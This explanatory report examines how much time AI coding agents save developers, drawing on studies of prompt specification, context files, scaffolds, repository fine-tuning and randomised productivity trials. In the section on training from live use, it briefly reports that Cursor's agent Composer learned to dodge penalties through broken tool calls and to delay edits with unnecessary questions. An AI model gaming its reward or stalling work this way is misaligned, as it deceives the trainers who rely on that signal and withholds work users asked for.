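A better prompt can help when a model lacks a fact it needs for a task, but running the model again won't. Improving prompts and scaffolds mostly takes the developer's own time. Time spent preparing for a single task counts toward c, the time spent on each attempt, while time spent on a file or tool that serves many tasks is spread over all of them.

### Specifying the task

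A model often responds to a gap in a request with a guess instead of a question, and the developer may not notice until review. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of underspecified tasks, left out different parts of each request or made them vague. When the goal was missing or vague, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. Missing or vague context added about 67,000 tokens per task without improving results, and agents broke constraints more often when those were missing or vague.

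In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people to write a Python function with ChatGPT-4o. A third could start prompting straight away. Before prompting, another third filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer one that also covered edge cases, forbidden behaviour, tie-breaking rules and properties that must always hold.

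The short template reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7%, and the longer one reduced them by 47.2%. People without the longer template overestimated how correct their code was by about 23 percentage points. The tasks contained deliberate gaps and the model was old, so the effect may be smaller with a clear bug report and a current model. The study measured correctness, not time.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3, a newer model, 2,700 times on five real software issues, varying the description and the effort setting. Cutting a full specification down to a short user story made runs 30% more expensive, and the agent took 16% more steps to reach a solution. The success rate did not measurably change, but it had little room to improve because the agent solved four of the five issues at least 98% of the time.

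The most useful part of the specification was a set of concrete examples, each giving a situation and the expected result. Without them, the agent needed 7% more steps. Removing the general statement of the same requirement made no measurable difference. Leaving out the examples added 20% to the number of steps at low effort, compared with 2% at maximum effort, so a developer who chooses a low setting for speed has more reason to write them. Pasting in the raw output of a failing test was often the cheapest option at low effort, and it takes almost no preparation.

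Adding detail to a prompt does not always improve the code. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) includes a case where a model wrote correct code from a vaguer prompt but not from the complete one. On one benchmark, making prompts worse had almost no net effect. Developers should therefore focus on details the model would otherwise have to guess.

### The same task with two prompts

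Suppose a shop's order export drops the leading zeros from postcodes, and a developer would need 40 minutes to fix it by hand. The accounting system reads the exported columns by position, but nobody has written that down. A vague request might be: "Fix the postcode bug in the order export." A specification might be: "In export/orders.py, write postcodes as text so that they keep their leading zeros. Don't change the column order, because the accounting system depends on it. Add a test that exports the postcode 01067, and run only tests/test_orders.py."

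The table uses invented but plausible figures, with times in minutes.

| | Vague request | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | 1 | 6 |
| Attended waiting | 4 | 2 |
| Review | 8 | 5 |
| Usable rate | 50% | 75% |
| Repairing a usable result | 12 | 4 |
| Expected total, including work by hand after a failure | 39 | 26 |

The specification takes five minutes longer to write than the vague request. It saves the developer two minutes because the agent doesn't have to search for the file or run every test, and three because the result is easier to review, so c is 13 minutes either way. The higher usable rate saves another seven minutes, and the shorter repairs save six. Compared with working by hand, the specification saves 14 minutes and the vague request saves very little.

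Even if the usable rate stayed at 50%, the specification would save four minutes compared with the vague request. With the rates in the table, the developer could spend up to 19 minutes writing it and still finish no later than with the vague request. But the person who can write the best specification may gain the least from it. For example, a maintainer who could fix the bug by hand in 15 minutes would need about 20 with the specification.

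### Splitting the task and supplying files and commands

Splitting a large task limits how much work a single failure can ruin. On GPT-5's time-horizon curve, the chance of success is about 53% for a two-hour task and 77% for a 30-minute one. A developer who hands over a two-hour task whole, and does it by hand if the agent fails, can expect 57 minutes of manual work. Splitting it into four half-hour parts reduces this to about 28 minutes. Splitting saves time overall if each of the three extra attempts adds less than about ten minutes of prompting and review.

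The developer has to check each part before the agent starts the next. If the parts succeed or fail independently, all four succeed only 35% of the time, so an unsupervised agent would do better with the single large task. Dividing the work can also take a while if the parts depend on each other.

Naming the file or system to change helps keep the agent from changing the wrong one. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 kinds of task in deploying and running software. An ambiguous target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. A maintainer can usually name the file in seconds, but someone new to the repository may spend longer looking for it than the agent would.

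Commands are also worth including when the obvious one is slow or wrong. An agent without the command for running a single test may run the whole suite after every edit, and the developer may have to wait for it. Copying the right command into a prompt takes seconds, and developers who need it for every task can put it in a context file.

### What context files change

A context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains standing instructions that an agent reads before it works. A short example in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) contains the commands for installing and testing the project, along with instructions to use a particular import syntax and to run single tests instead of the whole suite. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 74% of projects with such instructions include rules on code conventions and 73% include rules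 on building the software.

Experiments on context files have had conflicting results. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents finished sooner with the files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found higher costs and no reliable gain in success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on the same tasks to try to explain the conflict. In *Skill Issue* (Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev, 2026), an optimisation program called GEPA wrote a file for each repository by repeatedly testing and revising it.

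| Study | Tasks | Agents and models | Success with the file | Time or cost with the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 small changes in 10 repositories | Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | Not measured | Median run fell from 99 to 70 seconds |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, files by developers | 138 tasks in 12 repositories | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | Up 2.4%, possibly by chance | Cost rose 13% with Sonnet 4.5 and 42% with GPT-5.2 |
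| Gloaguen and colleagues, files by AI | The same 138 tasks and 300 from SWE-bench Lite | The same | Down 2% and 0.5%, possibly by chance | Cost rose 23% and 20% |
| Khatri | 17 tasks in 3 repositories | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 53% to 56% with Claude Code, 59% to 57% with Codex | No consistent change in time |
| Kozyrev and colleagues | 69 test tasks in 3 repositories | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 43 to 51 tasks solved, possibly by chance | 15 and 20 minutes fell to 6 and 8 on two further issues |

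Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Lulla and colleagues looked only at small changes and did not test whether the code was correct. They checked 50 results by hand to make sure they were serious attempts, but an agent could still have finished sooner by testing less. They suspect that context files saved agents from exploring the repository, but Gloaguen and colleagues measured this and found that agents reached the relevant files no sooner with a context file, even though most context files contained an overview of the repository.

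The contents of a context file matter because agents generally follow them. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. The files also led agents to run more tests and read more code, which helps explain the higher cost.

An instruction can also save time. One repository in Khatri's study had a test suite that took more than 20 minutes, and its context file warned about this. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and its average time fell by 23%. This result comes from five tasks, and Codex didn't show the same effect. In a repository with faster tests, Claude Code took 82 seconds longer when it had the context file.

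Khatri also proposes that each study may have picked tasks where its agent had little room to improve. A context file can't change the success rate on tasks that an agent always or never solves, and the tasks in between differed from agent to agent. This could explain conflicting success rates, but it doesn't address the difference in time that Lulla and colleagues reported. Khatri's sample was also so small that even a true difference of 30 percentage points would have shown up only 57% of the time.

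Khatri examined changes that had narrowly failed and found mostly errors in design or detailed logic, not missing facts about the repository. This weakens the case for using context files to improve test results. The finding is less informative about the unstated rules that a maintainer cares about, such as where a change belongs or how to format it, because tests often don't check them. A context file that helps an agent follow such rules could reduce repair time without affecting the agent's test score, but none of these experiments measured repair time.

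A maintainer of koog, one of the repositories that Kozyrev and colleagues studied, reviewed the generated files and most valued facts that people learn by working on the project, such as which modules may depend on which. A file from a second optimiser included the previously unwritten fact that adding a module means changing three files. The maintainer saw little use for general advice on good practice. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend including only instructions the agent can't already find in the repository.

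Writing a short file by hand might take half an hour. If the file saves a minute of prompting per task, the developer recovers that time after 30 tasks, not counting the time spent keeping the file up to date. Outdated files can do harm. An early version of Kozyrev and colleagues' method produced files that described parts of the code that no longer existed, and agents that followed them failed.

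Generating the GEPA file for koog cost $369 in model use, about the price of two and a half hours of developer time at $150 an hour. On the two open koog issues, the file made the agent about 11 minutes faster and $2.67 cheaper on average. A developer who waited for the agent would recover the cost after about 12 such issues, while one who did other work in the meantime would need about 138.

A test on two issues with one run each is too small to rely on. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, reports that a single run with a twelve-line file took 44% longer than one without it, but repeating each condition five times showed that this result was misleading. A team that wants to judge its own file needs repeated runs on several tasks.

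### Choosing a scaffold

A scaffold can prevent failures that come from poor tools or badly managed context, such as edits that don't apply or old output taking up context needed for the task. In early 2025, the choice of scaffold could matter a good deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as solving 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold and 63.2% with one that had more tools. Developers in the 2025 trial used the same model. The survey's figures show a smaller gap for the later Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 74.2% with the minimal scaffold and 76.2% with Google's own. These comparisons did not hold every setting constant.

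*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, February 2026) compared two commercial scaffolds with METR's own. METR normally uses ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, or Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and runs the highest-rated one. Claude Code and Codex have more elaborate prompts, and each company tuned its scaffold for its own models.

METR compared scaffolds by repeatedly resampling its data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex gave a longer time horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

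METR's result surprised some observers. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* had argued that much of the recent gain in real-world capability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR had missed it by not testing them. The author later admitted overlooking METR's test and was still trying to make sense of the result. One possible explanation is that people usually check in on these tools as they work, while METR's agents worked alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, though no user was there to reply.

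Later comparisons also found small differences in success:

- For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), researchers ran four models on 58 chains of tasks with a minimal scaffold and three fuller ones. None of the fuller scaffolds raised any model's first-attempt success rate.
- In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the task itself explained 32%. But one of the three models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.
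- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points in success, but up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task.

The amount of context a model can hold may explain why some scaffold features matter only in certain set-ups. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which the scaffold shortened old tool results as the context filled up. When space was tight, this roughly doubled the share of failing tests the agent fixed, but it made almost no difference when there was plenty.

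None of these comparisons timed a developer. The closest evidence is the test of the tool for supervising parallel agents, but it left out code review. Two scaffolds with the same score can still take different amounts of a developer's time. Vats and Golev point out that the user still waits during steps in which an agent does nothing. A developer with a capable model may gain more from a scaffold that is cheap, quick and easy to supervise than from one with a slightly higher score. Switching scaffolds also takes time, because the developer has to set up permissions and commands and learn new habits.

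### Giving the agent a way to check its work

If an agent has no usable way to check its work, the developer has to find every error, and each one can mean another prompt, wait and review. A test that fails before the change and passes afterwards lets the agent find some of these errors itself. Writing the test might take five or ten minutes, but in a project that requires tests, the developer would have to write it anyway.

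The check an agent uses while working has to run in the same conditions as the final check. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, that was different from the one used for grading. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt part of the project with the scaffold's copy, and the grader then crashed.

A single test also doesn't show whether the change has broken something else, so the full suite still has to run before the merge. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests that should have kept passing. This happened in 26% of task chains with the minimal scaffold and in 36% to 62% with the other scaffolds.

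The developer may also save time by limiting how long the agent keeps trying. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so a run that has gone on much longer than usual is more likely to fail.

### Practice and skill

The slowdown in the 2025 trial did not shrink over developers' first 50 hours of using Cursor, and only two developers used it for longer than that. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed issues each developer completed also made little difference to the size of the slowdown. The developers therefore probably didn't lack a basic skill they could have learned in a few days.

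Becker and colleagues also warn that people who use AI a lot may get worse at working without it. If so, part of an experienced user's speedup could come from working more slowly without AI.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied four engineers at AKE Technologies, a company that programs industrial robots. The engineers had 7 to 14 years of experience with their robot programming software. They worked on six types of task on each of two days, eight weeks apart, using an agent for half the types on the first day and for the other half on the second. One engineer missed the second day. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The agent did well only at generating highly repetitive code for the robot's movements between positions.

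Fares and Herbold partly blame the engineers' inexperience with agents. The engineers delegated even trivial edits, such as adding a comma, and the agent often regenerated large parts of the code. As conversations grew longer, the agent drifted away from solutions that had been nearly right. The researchers had prepared three sets of instructions for common jobs, but the engineers used them only once.

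The engineer who used AI almost daily finished two tasks with the agent, while the one who rarely or never used it finished none. But the first engineer was also faster on every task that either of them finished without AI, so the difference may reflect general speed rather than skill with agents.

Other explanations concern the set-up:

- The company's confidentiality rules excluded cloud models, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from 2025.
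- The engineers wrote in ABB RAPID, a specialised robot language that the model had probably seen much less of than Python.
- The agent could read the code but not see the simulation in which engineers check the robot's movements.
- Claude Code ran in a terminal, while the engineers were used to graphical tools.

Before the second day, the researchers gave the agent the RAPID manual, the task descriptions and a CLAUDE.md file. It could now use this information, which the engineers had rarely supplied, without being asked. On the second day, 5 of 8 solutions had no violations of the company's coding standards, up from 2 of 10 on the first. But the engineers finished only 1 of 9 tasks with the agent, down from 3 of 12. They may also have practised during the eight weeks between the two days, so the study can't show whether practice or the new set-up improved the code.

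With so few engineers and so many possible causes, the results don't show how much training would help. The trivial edits are the clearest case for training, because an engineer can add a comma in seconds without a better model.

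## Fine-tuning a model on one repository

The developers in the 2025 trial had knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked, for example that an odd-looking line had to stay for backwards compatibility. A context file can hold such a fact, but somebody has to think of it and write it down. Fine-tuning on the repository might give the model many such facts and habits at once, if the code or its history contains them.

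### What the repository records

An agent can often learn names, formats and how functions call one another by reading the code, without fine-tuning. One developer in a study by Becker and colleagues said Cursor had found a test helper function that the developer hadn't known existed.

The commit history records connections between files that are hard to see in the code. *Stratum* (2026), which describes a memory system for coding agents, examined 852 commits in four repositories. In 76.5% of the pairs of files that changed in the same commit, neither file imported the other. Some of these probably changed together by chance, but others will be files that a developer has to update together.

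Fine-tuning can't teach a model the reasons for code that developers never wrote down. If no comment, test, commit message or review explains an unusual line of code, the model can learn that the line exists but not when it is safe to remove.

Choices that vary from case to case are also hard to learn. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) trained models at IBM on a database product with 13 million lines of code. One model completed an error-logging call with usable values for every required argument, but chose a different severity level from the developers. A prompt could specify the level, but the developers did not want to write a prompt even half as long as the code they needed.

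### How the training works

The simplest method is continued training on the code. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *RAG or Fine-tuning?* by joining 120,000 C++ files from the Chinese company Tencent into one long stream, cutting it into blocks and training models to predict each next token. Finkler and colleagues instead paired the start of a file with the next complete piece of code, such as the arguments of a function call. They added an end marker to each piece, so the model also learned where to stop.

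This teaches a model to write code that resembles the project's. It doesn't teach an agent to find and fix a bug, and Peng, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Spot*, saw negligible gains on agent tasks when they tried it. They used supervised training on past faults instead:

1. Undo an old pull request, which puts a bug back into the current code.
2. Have a stronger model, the teacher, fix the bug, and record every command it runs and every result.
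3. Train the smaller model to reproduce those steps.

The researchers also recorded the teacher explaining the code's design, filling in missing functions and writing tests for old bugs. Training on the tests helped most with fixing issues. Without them, the share of issues solved on Django, a web framework, fell from 24% to 16%.

Many repositories lack good tests, so Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, devised a method that needs none. The teacher gets a vague instruction to fix some type of bug near a randomly chosen function, and then describes its change as a pull request. In a second run, it tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The researchers score the match as

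r = (changed lines that appear in both runs) / (changed lines in the first run)

Models trained on runs with no matching lines did about as well as those trained on perfect matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how to search a codebase and turn an intention into an edit even from a wrong fix.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns without a teacher by attempting tasks and becoming more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A project's tests can provide the reward, but the team has to run them on a huge number of attempts, and a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from.

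Developers' decisions to accept or reject suggestions can also provide the reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trained its autocomplete model this way. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the developer's chance of accepting it, *a*, is above a threshold *t*. An accepted suggestion earns 1 − *t*, a rejected one costs *t*, and showing nothing earns zero. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

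*a*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *a*)*t* = *a* − *t*

This is positive only above the threshold. With *t* at 25%, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to read.

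A single team would struggle to train a model on live use as Cursor does, because each training step needs fresh data from the latest version. Cursor's autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day from all its users. Cursor also trains its agent, Composer, on live use, with a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev, this made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to be kept and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to avoid penalties by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

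### Retrieval and stored notes

Retrieval needs no training. A search tool finds relevant code in the repository and adds it to the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning by having six small models predict the next line of Tencent's code. On their own, the models got the line exactly right 25% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 44%, a keyword search called BM25 raised it to 54%, and the two together raised it to 57%.

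Retrieval was also much quicker to set up than fine-tuning. Indexing the code for BM25 took two minutes, while training took between 3.5 and 41 hours on eight GPUs. Unlike fine-tuning, however, retrieval slowed the model during use. Adding five retrieved snippets made the average prompt ten times longer and cut the model's processing speed by 78%.

Finkler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning helped more than retrieval. They counted the edits needed to turn a model's output into the correct code, ignoring anything after the best stopping point. For function calls in the database product, the Granite model's output needed 84 edits untuned, 82 with retrieval and 42 after fine-tuning. The search method may explain the disagreement. Finkler and colleagues used a general-purpose text model to find similar code, and Wang and colleagues found that one poor search model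 helped no more than picking snippets at random.

Neither experiment resembles a current agent, which can search, read what it finds and search again. IBM's developers rated waits of more than a couple of seconds poorly. The tuned model filled in the logging call in about one second, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B took at least 30 seconds and did worse. But GPT-OSS-120B had seen only the start of the file and could not look up other logging calls.

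Stored notes are another option. With the method in *Learning to Commit* (2026), an agent attempts changes that developers have already made, compares its attempts with theirs and saves the conventions it missed as notes. The method worked on one industrial codebase, but the researchers have yet to test it on a range of projects. Notes also go out of date because, as *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out, updating the code doesn't update them. But a maintainer can correct a wrong note in a minute, which isn't possible with an error in a model's weights.

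### Gains on single repositories

*SWE-smith* (2025) trained models on SymPy, a mathematics library. *Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 409 Python repositories. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

| Study | Base model | Repository data | Test | Comparison | After repository training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
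| Wang and colleagues | Six models, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | 120,000 C++ files | Predict the next line | 25% untuned, 54% with retrieval | 44%, or 57% with retrieval |
| Hotsko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Test code from each repository | Predict the value a test expects | 47% untuned, 48% with retrieval | 64% |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 8,000 agent runs per repository | Fix 231 issues in 7 repositories | 3% untuned, 15% after general training | 19% |
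| *SWE-smith* | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 700 agent runs on SymPy | Fix 22 SymPy issues | 14% after general training | 21% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 8,000 agent runs per repository | Fix issues in Django, SymPy and Sphinx | Teacher: 51%, 49% and 44% | 52%, 51% and 37% |

The most informative comparison is with training on other repositories. Peng and colleagues' model improved by 16 percentage points, but the same number of examples from other repositories would have given about 11.5 of those points. The other 4.5 came from training on the target repository. The gain on SymPy is larger, but it amounts to fewer than two extra fixes across 22 issues.

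The specialised models learned more than where to find the relevant code. When Peng and colleagues told the generally trained model which files and functions to change in Django, it solved 19% of the issues. The Django specialist solved 24% without being told. The specialist also took 23% fewer turns than the generally trained model, which could shorten the developer's wait.

### How fine-tuning can fail

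A repository's code changes, so a model trained on last year's version may call functions that no longer exist. Hotsko and colleagues tested a network that reads a repository and generates an adapter for it, without a separate training run. On tasks taken from the commit history of unfamiliar repositories, adapters based on a single snapshot scored 56%, while adapters updated after every commit scored 60%. The gap grew from about 3.5 points on early commits to 6 on late ones. But adapters trained separately on each repository's earlier commits did about as well on its later commits as the updated adapters did, so a fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily go out of date right away.

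**A model trained on a repository's code learns its outdated patterns along with its good ones.** Finkler and colleagues suggest filtering out code that contains deprecated names or is too old. Somebody who knows the project has to choose those filters, which adds to the preparation time.

**General ability falls.** After training on Tencent's code, the six models' average score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, fell from 45% to 34%. Specialising in one repository can also hurt performance on others. Peng and colleagues' model specialised for Django solved 9% of SymPy issues, compared with 21% for the generally trained model.

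**Test answers leak into training.** Finkler and colleagues had to keep whole files out of the training data, because training on other parts of a test file gave better scores than developers' experience supported. Peng and colleagues trained only on material from before the end of 2020 and tested on later changes. Shen and colleagues did not use the test issues to create training tasks, but they took snapshots of each repository from across the period the tests covered, so later snapshots could contain the fixes for earlier test issues. A team can avoid this by splitting its history at a date, as Peng and colleagues did.

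**A newer general model outperforms the tuned one.** *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as solving 96% of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark from which Shen and colleagues took their test issues. Even if all 20 of its failures in 500 tasks were among the 231 Django tasks, Opus 5 would have solved 91% of those, compared with 52% for the Django specialist. The specialist's short context is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

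Results on public projects may overstate how well general models work, though. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that models rely on familiar names from well-known repositories, and needed more effort to navigate the code when the researchers replaced those names. Models lack this familiarity with private repositories, so fine-tuning has a better chance of helping there. Fine-tuning also suits companies whose confidentiality rules exclude cloud models, such as the robot programming company AKE Technologies.

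### How many tasks pay for a retraining

None of these studies timed developers with and without a tuned model. Finkler and colleagues came closest by asking developers to try one in their normal work. The developers preferred it to the untuned version, and one called its suggestions "concise and easy to modify", but this doesn't show that it saved them time. Becker and colleagues measured time, but with general models.

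The break-even calculation therefore has to start from an assumed saving. If each retraining takes *S* staff hours and the tuned model saves *m* minutes per task, the team recovers its time after

N = 60*S* / *m* tasks

Suppose that preparing the data, training the model and testing it take 40 staff hours, and that the tuned model saves three minutes per task. The team must then use it on 800 tasks before the next retraining to recover those hours. Twenty developers who each finish two suitable tasks a week would take 20 weeks, by which time the code will have changed and a better general model may be available. A hundred developers would take four weeks.

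Shen and colleagues spent about $1,300 on computing for each repository. That equals 8.7 hours of developer time at $150 an hour and adds 173 tasks to the threshold. If the saving per task shrinks steadily from three minutes to zero as the code changes, it averages 1.5 minutes, and the original threshold of 800 tasks doubles to 1,600. If the team can reuse its scripts and retrain in 10 staff hours, 200 tasks that each save three minutes are enough to recover that time.

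Saving three minutes per task is also a fairly demanding assumption. If a usable result saves 50 minutes before counting the time spent on the attempt, the usable rate would have to rise by six percentage points. Peng and colleagues gained 4.5 points from repository training. If that benchmark gain carried over to real work, it would save about 2.2 minutes per task, and the team would need about 1,100 tasks to break even.

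The team has to measure the saving against the best tool it could otherwise use, usually a current general model that can search the repository and read a good context file. A small fine-tuned model may be much better than its untuned version and still be slower to work with than that alternative. In that case *m* is negative, and the total time lost grows with every task.

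## Testing for a speedup on individual tasks

The break-even formula predicts whether AI should save time. To test this, a team has to time comparable tasks, randomly choosing the ones on which AI is allowed. If developers choose instead, they will use AI on the tasks that suit it, and the comparison will mix the effect of the tool with the differences between the tasks.

### Running a trial

Developers start by listing real tasks they intend to do, each with a short description and a type, such as bug fix or new feature. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues asked each developer for at least ten tasks, enough for 20 to 40 hours of work. Developers then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, after which they can't add tasks to the list.

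A coin flip then decides whether the developer may use AI on the task. METR gave developers all their assignments at once and let them choose the order, so a developer could have saved the no-AI tasks for when they had the most energy. Nobody reported doing this, but a team can prevent it by revealing each assignment only when work on the task begins. One group may also get harder tasks by chance. A team with a long list can reduce that risk by pairing tasks with similar forecasts and flipping a coin to decide which task in each pair allows AI. METR randomised 25 early tasks in blocks for a similar reason, but stopped because the developers' lists were too short.

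For the earlier example of the export that drops leading zeros from postcodes, a log entry might read "bug fix, forecast 40 minutes without AI and 25 with it, AI allowed, 28 minutes of work before review and 6 after". The total is 34 minutes, excluding the wait for review. If an agent runs in the background, the total should exclude time the developer spends on other work, but include time spent checking on the agent and getting back into the task.

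METR paid developers by the hour. A bonus for each finished task might have led them to split tasks or lower their standards. A manager creates similar pressure by announcing that the trial will decide whether the company keeps its AI subscriptions.

The analysis keeps every task in the group assigned by the coin flip. If a developer could use AI but wrote the code by hand, the task still counts as AI-allowed. Grouping tasks by whether developers actually used AI would bring back the selection bias that the coin flip removed.

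Unfinished tasks are harder to deal with. In the 2025 trial, developers failed to finish seven AI-barred tasks and six AI-allowed ones. They chose to drop another 24, most often because the task proved too hard, and the researchers checked that the reasons were unrelated to the random assignment. The slowdown was 42% among developers who finished all their AI-barred tasks, compared with 21% among those who finished everything. With only 16 developers, leaving out a few can change the estimate substantially.

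### Turning task times into a percentage

The team can then fit the equation that Becker and colleagues used:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

As before, T is the time a task took, AI is 1 or 0 depending on the coin flip, F is the forecast without AI, and S = e^β − 1 gives the percentage change in time. The equation omits the forecast with AI, but the team can use it later to check whether developers know which tasks suit AI.

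Suppose β is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.08. Since e^−0.22 is 0.80, AI reduces task time by an estimated 20%. The 95% confidence interval for β extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −0.377 to −0.063, which converts to a time saving of between 6% and 31%. Reading β directly as a percentage is roughly accurate when β is close to zero, but a β of −0.69 means that AI halves the time, not that it cuts it by 69%.

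Some researchers report how many times as fast people work, which is 1/(1 + S). A 20% speedup makes people 1.25 times as fast, and someone who works twice as fast takes 50% less time.

The conversion assumes that times are about as variable with AI as without it, after allowing for the forecast. AI may well break this assumption by making most tasks a little quicker and a few much longer. Suppose the standard deviation of log time is 0.6 without AI and 0.8 with it, and that log times follow a bell curve. A β of −0.14 would look like a 13% speedup, but the total hours would be the same in both groups, because a few very long tasks would cancel out the time saved on the others. The team should therefore compare average times as well.

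Becker and colleagues used HC3 standard errors, which allow some tasks to be more variable than others. When they instead resampled whole developers and then tasks within each developer, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. The wider interval is better for a team that wants to apply the result to developers outside the trial.

### How many tasks are enough

The 2025 result gives a starting point for planning a test. Its 95% interval, from +2% to +39%, runs from 0.02 to 0.33 on the log scale. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was about 0.08 on 246 tasks. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

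To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a team needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. (This is 1.96 for the usual significance test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) A 10% saving is a β of −0.105, so the standard error has to fall to about 0.038, which takes roughly 1,100 similar tasks. For a saving of s, the number is

N ≈ 12 / (ln(1 − s))²

The table assumes that ten developers each finish two suitable tasks a week.

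| True saving | Tasks needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,600 | 229 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 54 |
| 20% | 240 | 12 |
| 30% | 95 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 1 to 2 |

A team of ten can test within two weeks whether AI halves its task times, but it needs a year to detect a 10% saving, and the tools will have changed several times by then.

A small trial can miss a real saving or exaggerate it. With 246 tasks, a team would detect a true 10% saving only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise might wrongly conclude that AI made no difference. When the team did detect the saving, its estimate would be too high, because only estimates above about 14% are statistically significant with that many tasks. A company that hears only about its successful pilots will therefore overestimate how much time AI saves.

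Careful forecasts of how long each task will take reduce the number of tasks a team needs to test. In the 2025 trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6. If the correlation is the same on the log scale, a team without forecasts would need about 1,700 tasks instead of 1,100.

### METR's repeat of the trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat trial that METR began in August 2025. The data cover 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

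| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the repeat study include zero. Averaging its two estimates, weighted by precision, gives a saving of about 6%, with an interval from a 16% saving to a 5% slowdown. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but six of the developers in the first study did not return for the second.

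The repeat was also less precise than its size suggests. If its task times had varied only as much as those in the first trial, 800 tasks would have given a standard error of about 0.044, but the published intervals imply about 0.058. With as much variation as in the repeat, a team would need around 1,900 tasks to detect a 10% saving.

METR worries most about the developers and tasks missing from its data. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Among developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

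The effect of holding tasks back can be large. Suppose AI saves 10% on four tasks out of five and 60% on the fifth, and all five take equally long by hand. The true saving is 20%, but if developers withhold every task like the fifth, the trial will show 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept tasks without AI. Better tools therefore can't fully explain the refusals, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

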